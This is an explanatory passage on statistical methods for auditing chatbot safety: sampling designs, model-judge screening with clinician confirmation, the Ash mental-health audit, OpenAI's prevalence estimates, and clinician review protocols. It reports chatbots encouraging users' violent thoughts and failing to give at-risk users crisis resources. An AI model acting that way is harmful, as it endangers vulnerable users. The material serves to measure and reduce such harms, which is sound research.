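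Visits can also cluster by clinic. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* reports a median correlation of 0.01 across 17 primary-care studies and cites another review that found 0.045. The Kenyan sample of 1,500 averaged about 94 visits per clinic, so the design effect would be 1.9 with the first correlation and 5.2 with the second. The planned value of 2 was reasonable if harmful advice clusters as weakly as most medical outcomes do. But it may cluster more strongly. For example, a scale that drops its unit, as in the invented case of the feverish child, would affect children at one clinic and none at the others.

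Whether the interval needs a correction for clustering depends on the claim. Agweyu and colleagues drew visits at random from all 16 clinics and published an uncorrected interval of 6.5% to 9.3% around their rate of 7.8%. That interval is adequate for describing those clinics in those three months. Predicting the rate in other clinics requires allowing for differences between clinics, and with the planned design effect of 2 the interval widens to about 5.9% to 9.8%.

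### Samples that begin with a complaint

Complaints are the easiest way to find bad conversations, and an operator should read all of them. Moore and colleagues studied a sample of this kind, from 19 participants who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many had reported it through a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases. Reviewers reading random conversations might have needed years to collect enough of these exchanges to notice the pattern.

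The same study found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages, more than a thousand times OpenAI's estimate for signs of psychosis or mania. The definitions differ, but most of the gap must come from how the researchers selected logs, since they also excluded any without evidence of delusions. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such experiences may be rare and that their participants were only people willing and able to report them.

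Weighting cannot correct a sample of user complaints, because nobody knows how likely each user is to complain, and that likelihood varies with the harm. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. That share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, and they note that some people do not report harmful material because they went looking for it. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. A review that began with thumbs-down ratings would miss much of that harm.

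Drug regulators have long faced this problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies not to estimate a side effect's frequency from spontaneous reports. If the side effect appeared only after approval, they should instead apply the rule of three to the number of patients in their trials. This can overstate the frequency of a very rare reaction, because a small trial gives a high upper bound, but the error is on the side of caution.

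### Why the unflagged conversations need most of the reading

A risk-enriched sample takes more conversations from the part of the frame where reviewers expect trouble. Usually a screen divides the frame into flagged and unflagged conversations, and reviewers draw at random from both strata. The total is then:

unsafe conversations = (number flagged × unsafe share of flagged) + (number unflagged × unsafe share of unflagged)

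Dividing by the size of the frame gives the rate.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 chatbot conversations, a screen has flagged 10,000. Clinicians read 500 of the flagged conversations and find 100 unsafe, or 20%, which suggests that 2,000 of all the flagged conversations are unsafe. They also read 500 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find none unsafe. The best single estimate of the overall unsafe rate is therefore 2,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.2%.

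By the rule of three, however, up to 0.6% of the 990,000 unflagged conversations, or 5,940, could be unsafe. The true total could therefore be close to 8,000, in which case the screen flagged only a quarter of the unsafe conversations.

Suppose the clinicians have time to read another 500 conversations. Reading more flagged ones would shrink the margin on that part of the total from about 350 conversations to about 250. Reading unflagged ones and again finding nothing would lower the upper bound on missed cases from 5,940 to 2,970, which removes far more of the uncertainty.

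To measure the rate of unsafe conversations with a fixed amount of reading, survey statisticians generally divide the reading among strata in proportion to each stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no rating is √[rate × (1 − rate)]. The flagged stratum has 10,000 conversations and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives 4,000. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations is unsafe, the figure for the unflagged stratum is about 31,300, so it should get 89% of the reading. Even at 1 in 10,000, it should get 71%. A team that mainly wants to find faults to repair should read flagged conversations instead, since one in five contains a fault.

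A single conversation can also change the estimate sharply. Each unflagged conversation that the clinicians read counts as 1,980 in the estimate, so finding one unsafe conversation among the 500 would raise the estimated total from 2,000 to 3,980. The interval for missed cases would run from about 50 to 11,000. Before publishing a figure that rests on one conversation, an operator should probably have someone check the rating and then read more unflagged conversations.

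Reviewers should not pool the two strata without weighting them. In this example, pooling would give 100 unsafe conversations out of 1,000, or 10%, which is 50 times the weighted estimate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations to test how well models understand the people they talk to, keeps its groups apart for this reason. It has 1,227 user messages drawn without regard to whether a reply would need memory of earlier conversations, and another 373 chosen because a reply would need it. Every rate that describes ordinary traffic comes from the 1,227. The dataset also permanently records which group each message came from. A safety review should do the same, because the weights can't be calculated later without that record.

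Measures of a screen's quality also depend on the mix of safe and unsafe conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risk in chatbot replies, had a person check a model's labels on 644 replies. The study deliberately balanced the sample because real positives are rare, and it warns that its 92.4% accuracy does not describe a whole population. For the earlier screen with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the positive predictive value would rise from 8.3% to 98.9% if half the conversations were unsafe.

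### Giving each conversation its own chance

Most screens produce a score, and reducing that score to flagged or unflagged loses information. Reviewers can make the chance of selection rise with the score, then give each reviewed conversation an importance weight of 1 divided by that chance. If they find two unsafe conversations that each had a 1-in-10 chance of selection and one that had a 1-in-500 chance, the estimate is 10 + 10 + 500 = 520 unsafe conversations in the full set they sampled from.

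Pinterest draws such a sample every day. A post's chance of selection depends on how often people saw it and on a risk score from the site's safety models. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that low-scoring posts can still be selected, and it gives posts without a score a typical one. These steps matter because weighting can't correct for conversations that reviewers had no chance of drawing. In the three policy areas for which Dobi and colleagues give figures, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one drawn based on views alone. A language model labels most of Pinterest's sample, but the calculations would be the same if clinicians labeled it.

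A poor risk score does not bias the estimate, as long as each conversation's chance of selection is known. When Dobi and colleagues ran a simulation with a score that was much worse at separating violations from ordinary posts, the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval widened by 63%. An operator can therefore use an imperfect screen to choose what its clinicians read, provided they read enough to keep the interval useful.

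Leaning too hard on the score backfires. Suppose that 90 of 100 conversations have a weight of 10 and the other ten have a weight of 500. A common measure of the information left is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The effective sample size here is about 14, because ten conversations dominate the result. In the Pinterest simulation, selecting posts with probability proportional to their score narrowed the interval by 46%. Using the square of the score narrowed it by about another 15%, even though the effective sample size fell to 8% of the posts labelled. With the fourth power, the interval was almost three times as wide as with the plain score. A low effective sample size is therefore a warning that the estimate may be imprecise, but does not prove it, and reviewers should also track the number of unsafe cases in the sample.

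Model ratings can help after the draw as well. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a model rate every item, that people rate a random part, and that the human ratings correct the model's. With equal chances of selection, the simplest version is:

estimate = model's average over all items + average of (human rating − model rating) over the items people rated

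For instance, a model judge might rate 3.0% of 100,000 conversations unsafe. Clinicians then read a random sample of 1,000 and rate 2.0% unsafe, while the judge rated 3.2% of the same sample unsafe. The judge's rate was 1.2 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 3.0% − 1.2% = 1.8%. Even a bad judge does not bias this estimate, because each conversation's chance of being selected for the clinicians is known.

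The saving in human ratings depends on R², the squared correlation between human and model ratings. However many items the model rates, people still have to rate at least 1 − R² times as many as they would without it. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.7 and the model rates 2,000 items, so people need to rate only 65 to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone.

Model ratings save much less reading when failures are rare. For the screen with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, R² is about 0.07 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Under Kim's formula, even unlimited model ratings would save at most 7% of the clinicians' reading. The screen is useful mainly for giving some conversations a higher chance of selection than others. In Kim's calculations for unequal chances, it is also more efficient to read more where the model predicts human ratings poorly. With two groups of 500 items and R² values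 of 0.8 and 0.3, the best split of human ratings between the groups needed 94 ratings, while a poor split needed 195 for the same precision.

### Samples chosen for variety

Sometimes reviewers want to know how a system fails before they ask how often. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran a model over real patient records from England's National Health Service to look for problems with medicines. An experienced clinician then judged its findings. From a test set of 200,000 patients, the team selected three groups of 100:

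- patients who met at least one of ten indicators of risky prescribing, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma
- patients who met none but were similar in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor
- other patients who met none, of whom the model had flagged half

After the team removed records with poor data, 277 patients remained. Only 8,326 of the 200,000 patients met an indicator, so a random sample of 300 would have contained about 12 of them, only about one for each indicator. Deliberately mixing the sample gave the team enough difficult cases to describe 178 separate failures.

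The drawback is that raw percentages from the 277 patients do not apply to the region's patients as a whole. The model identified every problem and proposed the right action for 46.9% of the sample, but a different mix of patients would have produced a different figure. Specificity, for example, was 83.1% in the sample but 92.3% after the team reweighted part of the sample to resemble the population.

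For that calculation, Normand and colleagues used only the third group, in which 95 patients had usable data. The clinician confirmed a problem in 46 of the 51 flagged patients and found none in the 44 unflagged patients. The raw share with a problem is 46 of 95, or 48%. But the model had flagged 46.3% of a larger sample of patients without indicators, so the weighted estimate is 0.463 × 46/51, or about 42%. This estimate excludes the 4% of patients who met an indicator. Even if all of them had a problem, the overall figure would rise only to about 44%.

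The estimate of how often the model misses problems is much weaker. The reweighted sensitivity is 100%, but it depends on those 44 unflagged patients. By the rule of three, up to 6.8% of unflagged patients could have a problem that the model missed, which would lower the sensitivity to about 92%. If the team had another week of the clinician's time to improve this estimate, it should spend it on unflagged patients.

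## Screening conversations with a model before clinicians read them

When a problem is rare, clinicians who read conversations at random spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. In two-stage screening, a model judge first checks every conversation in the sample and flags those that seem to fit a written definition of the problem, such as a user who may be thinking about suicide. Clinicians then read the flagged conversations and confirm or reject each flag.

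Clinicians can correct the judge's false alarms this way, but not its misses. A real case reaches the final count only if the judge flags it and the clinicians then recognise it:

share of real cases found = judge's sensitivity × clinicians' sensitivity on flagged cases

If the judge flags 80% of real cases and the clinicians recognise 90% of those, the review finds 72%.

### What the screen looks for

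A model can screen conversations for signs of risk in the user's messages or for faults in the assistant's replies. Screening for faulty replies takes clinicians directly to the failures, but it doesn't show how many at-risk users received good replies, so clinicians can't calculate how often the assistant fails those users. Screening for at-risk users lets clinicians count both good and bad replies, but it misses conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous diet advice to someone who has shown no sign of an eating disorder.

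In *SafetyScan*, Suffoletto and Preiksaitis (2025) tested a screen that looks for worrying statements by both the client and the AI counsellor. They started with 37 transcripts of an AI counsellor talking to young adults about heavy drinking, in which human raters had found nothing concerning. They then made a second version of each transcript with one worrying statement inserted, such as a suicidal thought from the client or a discriminatory remark. The screen caught 34 of the 37 insertions (92%) and flagged none of the originals. The three it missed were all statements by the counsellor: two inappropriate responses and one unsupported treatment recommendation.

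The test was small, and it was probably easy because a sentence inserted into an unrelated conversation tends to stand out. With only 37 clean transcripts, the true specificity could be as low as 90.5%. At that specificity, if 1% of real conversations contained a problem, only about 9% of the screen's flags would be correct.

A screen also finds only the kinds of harm someone has defined. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were.

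### The Ash audit

Stamatis and colleagues used a two-stage process to screen 20,000 real conversations with the mental-health app Ash. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and supported a fifth author's research.

Ash has two live safeguards. Its conversational model is trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources, such as the American 988 lifeline. A separate classifier reads the user's messages in two steps. The first is quick and flags messages broadly, and the second uses a slower language model to check the flagged messages. If the classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns. The audit counted an end-to-end failure when a user at risk got crisis resources from neither the banner nor the model.

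The researchers drew 10,000 sessions at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. Each session had to contain at least three messages, so the sample excludes sessions in which someone wrote one desperate message, received one reply and left.

A model judge, which the researchers had calibrated against psychologists' ratings, read each session four times, each time scoring it 1 if it showed a risk of suicide or self-harm and 0 if it did not. Parts of the judge's published prompt would suit a live filter better than a retrospective screen. The prompt describes false positives as "deeply harmful" because an unneeded crisis intervention can upset a user and damage trust. In a retrospective review, a psychologist spends a few minutes on a false flag and the user never learns of it. The prompt also states that the session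 "was NOT flagged" by the live detection system, although that system had caught more than half of the sessions the judge flagged. Both statements could make the judge flag too few sessions. The researchers could measure the effect by running a corrected prompt on the same sessions.

Clinicians saw only sessions that the judge had flagged and the live classifier had missed. Two psychologists reviewed them, with a third to settle disagreements.

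| | September | December | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sessions in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Live classifier had also caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Went to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians found no risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
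| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one session, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" near the end. In another, Ash got the user to promise to reach out to a person but gave no hotline, though it recommended 988 two sessions later. In the third, the user wanted to self-harm, and Ash calmed them but didn't mention any resources. That user had received resources seven days earlier, received them again three days later, and left feedback that the conversation had helped. Stamatis and colleagues counted all three as failures, though some were arguable.

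The drop from three failures to none is weak evidence that Ash improved between the batches. If three failures were distributed at random among the 80 confirmed sessions, all three would occur in September about 17% of the time.

The live classifier missed at least 80 sessions with a real risk, but in 77 of them the conversational model offered crisis resources. An audit of the classifier alone would have made Ash look much less safe than it was.

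Clinicians did not read the 456 sessions that the classifier had caught. Those sessions passed simply because the classifier caught them, regardless of what the model wrote to the user. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that judging safety only by whether hotline text appears can mislead.

### Thresholds and clinicians' time

In September, a session went to the clinicians if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs. The clinicians could not sustain that volume of reading, so for December the researchers required three flags and kept the same judge, prompt and number of runs. The number of sessions sent to clinicians fell from 276 to 68. If two psychologists spend five minutes each on a session, that is 46 hours of work in September and 11 in December. The share of these sessions with a confirmed risk rose from 16% to 51%, so the clinicians read about two sessions for every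 confirmed risk instead of six.

The number of confirmed cases also fell, from 45 to 35. Some of that may simply reflect a different month, but a stricter threshold normally loses some real cases, and the ones it loses are mostly the ambiguous ones. Suppose that the judge has a fixed chance of flagging a given session on each run, and that the runs are independent:

| Chance of a flag on each run | At least 1 flag in 4 runs | At least 3 flags in 4 runs |
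|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 76% | 8% |
| 50% | 94% | 31% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 95% |

A session in which the user states a plan openly will nearly always meet either threshold. If the user only hints at a plan, and the judge flags the session on 30% of runs, the session will meet the September threshold three times out of four and the December threshold one time in twelve. The stricter threshold also removes almost all the harmless sessions that the judge flags by mistake, which is why it saves so much reading. Extra runs don't help if the judge can't interpret a user's private code, because it will probably miss the risk every time.

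To check what they had lost by using a stricter threshold, Stamatis and colleagues examined the 318 September sessions with only one or two flags. They found no end-to-end failures, so by the rule of three the failure rate in that group is below 0.94%. They describe these sessions as reviewed by clinicians, but only 276 sessions of any kind went to clinicians that month. The live classifier must have caught the rest, and clinicians could have read anywhere from 18 to 273 of the 318. The bound still holds if every session the classifier caught counts as a success. But it covers only at-risk users who got no resources, so it doesn't show how many at-risk users clinicians didn't see because of the stricter threshold.

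Having clinicians read a random quarter of the sessions with one or two flags would have been a better compromise. This would have cut their reading in that group by three quarters, and the researchers could have kept ambiguous cases in the estimate by counting each sampled session four times.

The pressure to raise thresholds grows with traffic. An app that screened a million sessions a month would send 27,600 to clinicians at the September setting and 6,800 at the December one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that had to review millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

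### Three failures and three different rates

The same three failures give very different rates depending on the denominator:

| Denominator | Failure rate |
|---|---:|
| All 20,000 sessions in the sample | 0.015% |
| The 800 sessions that the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| The 80 sessions in which clinicians confirmed a risk | 3.75% |

The lowest figure is a minimum. It is the number of failures that the screen found, divided by a total made up mostly of people who were in no danger.

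The abstract of the Ash audit reports a failure rate of 0.38% among the 800 sessions the judge flagged. But clinicians found no risk in a third of those sessions (264), so Ash could not have failed in them. More false alarms from the judge would lower the rate without making any user safer. Another 800 would have halved it to 0.19%.

The 0.38% rate also combines sessions selected under two different thresholds. Stamatis and colleagues describe it as the rate at the December threshold, which was three flags, but 318 of the 800 sessions would not have met that threshold. Applying it to both months leaves 258 sessions from September and 224 from December. All three failures met it, so the rate becomes 3 in 482, or 0.62%.

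The paper's stated primary metric was the share of clinician-confirmed sessions in which neither the banner nor the model provided crisis resources. By that definition, the rate is 3 in 80, or 3.75% (95% interval about 0.8% to 10.6%), ten times the figure in the abstract. The paper does report that 77 of the 80 users received resources, so readers can work out the higher rate, but the abstract gives only the lower one.

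Even so, 3.75% overstates the failure rate of the app as a whole, because the 80 sessions include only those the live classifier missed. If all 456 sessions that the classifier caught also involved a real risk, Ash failed in 3 of 536 at-risk sessions, or 0.56%. Clinicians never read those 456 sessions, so nobody knows how many involved a real risk. They could have estimated the number by reading a random sample of about 100.

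### The blinded check of 600 sessions

All these rates leave out users whom the judge missed. To look for them, Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 sessions at random from the 20,000 and gave them to clinicians who did not know what the judge or the classifier had decided. The clinicians found a risk in six sessions. The judge had flagged all six in at least three runs, and the model had given crisis resources in each session.

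This check is the strongest part of the audit because it doesn't depend on the judge to find the cases. It also helps estimate the missing denominator. Six at-risk sessions in 600 is 1%, which suggests about 200 among the 20,000. Three known failures in 200 would be 1.5%, between the 0.56% and the 3.75%. That estimate is rough, partly because it rests on only six cases and partly because it assumes there were no other failures.

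Six cases are also too few to show that the judge rarely misses anyone. If its sensitivity were 54%, the lower end of the interval, it would have missed about 92 of the estimated 200 at-risk sessions, and clinicians could have seen those only if they were in the random check.

Stamatis and colleagues also use the rule of three to report that the rate of end-to-end failures is below 0.5%. That rate is for all conversations, including the 99% in which there was no risk to respond to. In the full sample, 0.5% is 100 sessions, and only about 200 sessions involved risk. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that Ash failed half of the people who needed help, though nothing in the audit suggests that it did.

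The direct calculation for at-risk users gives a similar answer. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the failure rate p at which six cases without a failure would have a 2.5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/6) = 0.46

So the random check is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 46% among the users the safeguards exist to protect. By the rule of three, lowering that upper limit to 5% would require 60 at-risk sessions without a failure. To find that many, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 random sessions, ten times as many as they did.

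The researchers try to estimate the total number of failures by combining the two parts of the audit. They divide the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity, which gives 3 failures if the judge caught every case and about 5.5 if it caught only 54%. This works only if Ash fails as rarely in the sessions the judge missed as in those it flagged. That seems unlikely, because the live classifier and the conversational model look for the same kind of language as the judge and may miss the same obscure hints. If so, failures would be more common in the sessions the judge missed, and 5.5 would be too low.

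The case of the user who described self-harm through shapes and colours is a partial counterexample, because the conversational model correctly interpreted the code after the classifier had missed it. This shows that the safeguards don't always fail together, but a single case can't show how often they do.

Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They say that the random check can find only failures that occur at a meaningful rate, so it may miss rare but serious ones, and that users who share their data may differ from those who don't. They also say that they have not estimated how often risk goes unnoticed across all conversations, and that the method would need new prompts and new clinician checks before anyone used it for delusions, mania, substance use or eating disorders. They argue that the measures complement each other, because clinicians' review of flagged sessions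 finds actual failures and the random check puts an upper bound on how many others there could be.

That is a fair defence of the design, since the random 600 alone would have turned up no failures to learn from. But the two parts together still don't give a tight limit on the failure rate for a person at risk, which a clinician recommending the app would want to know. With little extra effort, clinicians could also read the sessions in which the live classifier showed a banner but the judge raised no flag. This would improve the design because any real case among those sessions would be one the judge had missed.

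### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

The October 2025 estimates from OpenAI cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT as well as suicide, psychosis and mania. To turn the shares into numbers of people, the last column uses the 800 million weekly users cited in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
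|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Emotional reliance here means an attachment that may harm a user's relationships or well-being, or lead them to neglect their obligations. The rows can't be added up because the same person may appear in more than one.

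OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of sensitive conversation and how the model should respond. It then measured how often such conversations occur in real traffic. The company describes the results as an initial analysis that may change materially, and says its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It does not give the system's sensitivity or specificity. Small errors matter at rates this low. A system that wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 unaffected users would produce a rate of 0.05% from false positives alone, which is most of the published 0.07% for psychosis and mania. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

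More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project by writing ideal answers, advising on policy and rating replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental-health situations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also had outside experts review its definitions, but it does not report that any clinician checked whether the users behind the 0.15% or the 0.07% were at risk. As published, the two figures come from a screen without the confirming stage that the Ash audit had.

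Confirmation would be harder on a general chatbot, where risk is rarer than on an app for people seeking help. If 1 in 1,000 conversations involved a risk, a judge as accurate as Ash's appeared to be in the random check would be correct in only about 11% of its flags. Clinicians would have to read about nine flagged conversations to find each real case, instead of two. But they could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 2 percentage points by reading a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations rather than all of them.

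The same post reports that the GPT-5 update cut replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the share that fell short before the update, so outsiders can't calculate how many people still received a poor reply. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from a test that OpenAI deliberately filled with difficult conversations, in which the new model met the standards in 91% of cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that error rates on its new mental-health tests do not represent average traffic, so multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people would not show how many received a poor reply.

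OpenAI has since published two updates without new estimates of how common these conversations are. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and announces tests with longer simulated conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) covers risk that becomes visible only across several conversations. A model now writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses when a later request might be dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations improved by 39%.

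A retrospective screen that reads one conversation at a time can miss risks that are only apparent in light of earlier sessions. Ash's judge received summaries of earlier sessions, but its prompt allowed a flag only if the current session justified one. If someone revealed a plan on Monday and asked a harmless-looking question about it on Thursday, the judge might not flag the second session.

OpenAI also has people check a screen's results while a product is running. Its *Our commitment to community safety* explains that parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, and that an automated system and trained human reviewers both help detect serious cases. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts,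 and that no parent account had received an alert.

OpenAI replied that linked accounts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests may have finished before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Common Sense Media, which published the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still got no timely alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations received any alerts. OpenAI could settle much of this dispute from its logs if they show when each account became active, when the system flagged a conversation, when a reviewer opened it and when the alert went out.

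## How clinicians review a conversation

Two clinicians can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the advice was safe. This may be because only one of them knows that the patient recovered, or because one counts a missing warning as an error and the other counts only wrong statements. Reviewers therefore need a protocol, written before the review, that specifies what information they will see, which questions they will answer and who decides when they disagree.

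Agweyu and colleagues published an unusually complete protocol for their review of GPT-4o's advice to clinicians in Penda Health's 16 Kenyan clinics. Their main safety result was that GPT-4o gave potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, and several details of the protocol affect how to interpret that figure.

### Recruiting reviewers

In January 2025, Penda advertised on social media for doctors who had completed an internship in Kenya, held a current licence and practised for at least one hour a week. Of the 162 applicants, 116 did not meet the requirements. Penda's staff read the CVs of the other 46, interviewed them by phone and hired 30.

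An hour a week is a lenient requirement. For the later randomised trial in the same clinics, Agweyu and colleagues used six Kenyan family physicians with 10 to 16 years of experience as reviewers. Senior doctors may recognise more errors, but they are scarce, and with only six reviewers, each one's habits strongly affect the result.

Reviewers also need to know local conditions. A doctor in Chicago might mark advice as unsafe because it left out a scan that no clinic near the patient offers, or approve a drug that no pharmacy there stocks. Of the 108 doctors who rated notes for Korom and colleagues, 79 came from outside Kenya, so the researchers told them what resources the clinics had. Local doctors, however, may share the habits that a review should question. Korom and colleagues list antibiotic overprescription among the frequent errors in Kenyan health care, and a reviewer who overprescribes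 may not object when a model recommends unnecessary antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues reduced this risk by telling their evaluators to judge mainly by Kenya's national guidelines and giving them copies.

### What reviewers see

The Kenyan evaluators worked in a secure online portal. For each visit, they had the patient's details, the clinician's notes and the full exchange with the model. They could ask the study team about unclear data but could not discuss cases with each other.

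De-identified records can mislead reviewers. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had doctors check GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. The most common type of hallucination, with 15 cases, was a detail the model made up to fill a gap left by de-identification. In a retrospective review, by contrast, a correct detail can look invented if the model had the full text but the reviewers have only the redacted version. Staff can prevent this by marking every deletion.

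Reviewers who have only the written record can also reach different conclusions from a doctor who met the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. An on-site physician examined the patient and then rated both plans without knowing which was which. For 59 of the patients, academic physicians from Kano also rated the plans, using only the notes and test results.

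The academics and the on-site physicians were both local, but they disagreed about whether the model had helped. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the model's feedback lowered that share by 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians saw a drop of only 4 points for the same patients, which could be due to chance. Much of the gap seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The study can't settle whether the academics understood the long-term risks better or the on-site physicians had good reason to doubt that these patients would benefit from more aggressive treatment. The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the percentages don't apply to all patients.

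### Hiding the outcome

A reviewer who knows that a patient died will judge the advice more harshly. Psychologists distinguish outcome bias, which is letting the result affect one's view of the decision, from hindsight bias, which is believing the result was easier to predict than it was.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, measured both in 191 Dutch doctors. All of them read the same four cases, but the researchers randomly varied whether a case ended well, ended badly or had no stated ending. The table gives the share of doctors who rated the care as adequate in the three cases where the ending mattered:

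| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no difference. Knowing the outcome also changed the doctors' estimates of risk. For the abdominal pain case, they put the chance of a bad outcome at 15% when they didn't know the outcome and at 32% when they knew it was bad. A reviewer who knows the outcome may therefore misjudge how likely the advice was to cause harm.

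More experienced doctors in the Dutch study were just as biased, and thinking for longer doesn't seem to help either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to mark trainees' reasoning out of 10, where 6 is a pass. Identical reasoning scored 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The gap remained after the supervisors wrote detailed feedback and scored the cases again.

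The best remedy is to hide the outcome until the reviewer has rated the advice. Agweyu and colleagues extracted records that included follow-up outcomes, and they don't mention hiding these from the evaluators in their published methods. If the evaluators saw the outcomes, they may have rated the advice somewhat too leniently, because the study found no patient whom the model's advice had harmed.

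### Hiding other people's and models' verdicts

Reviewers should also rate a conversation before they learn what a colleague or a model judge thought of it. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots on adolescent mental health, clinicians decided which criteria applied to a conversation, how well the chatbot had met them and which messages showed this before they saw the automated result. They did not know which chatbot they were judging or what other clinicians had written.

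Hiding a screen's verdict from reviewers is harder when they receive only flagged conversations, because they can guess that each one is suspicious. In the Ash audit, the verdict was hidden for the 600 random sessions. Stamatis and colleagues could have hidden it for the flagged sessions too by putting both groups in the same queue.

When reviewers compare two versions of a system, the order in which they read them also affects their judgments. In the Nigerian study, physicians tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly. A software fault had put the unassisted plan first for almost four weeks, so Abaluck and colleagues dropped those visits from the ratings, leaving 491 of 660. The physicians also guessed which plan the model had influenced slightly better than chance, and they preferred the plan they believed was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

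A review portal can enforce most of these precautions by showing the record in stages. The reviewer first reads the conversation up to the user's question and lists what a safe reply would have to include. The portal then shows the reply, and the reviewer rates it. The portal shows what the user did next, what happened to the patient and what the judge decided only after the reviewer has saved that rating.

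### Rating likelihood and severity

The Kenyan form had at least 30 questions. They covered the quality of the clinician's own note, the model's reasoning and communication, hallucinations, local guidelines, safety and what the clinician changed afterwards.

Safety questions work best when they separate how likely harm is from how bad it would be. In one visit in Kenya, the model failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. She probably did not have an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb), but if she did, the omission could have killed her. An unnecessary antihistamine, by contrast, is fairly likely to make a patient drowsy but rarely does anything worse. On a single scale from safe to dangerous, one reviewer might give both errors the same score and another might score them very differently.

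In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians rated a model's advice on breathing support in 20 cases. The advice contained errors in 11 cases. The physicians thought harm was unlikely in seven of the 11, but judged that two of the errors could lead to severe harm or death.

Reviewers have several scales to choose from:

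| Scale | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan review, clinicians' notes | Likelihood | None, low, moderate, guaranteed |
| Kenyan review, clinicians' notes | Severity | Mild, moderate, severe, life-threatening |
| Kenyan review, model's advice | Overall concern | None, minor, major |
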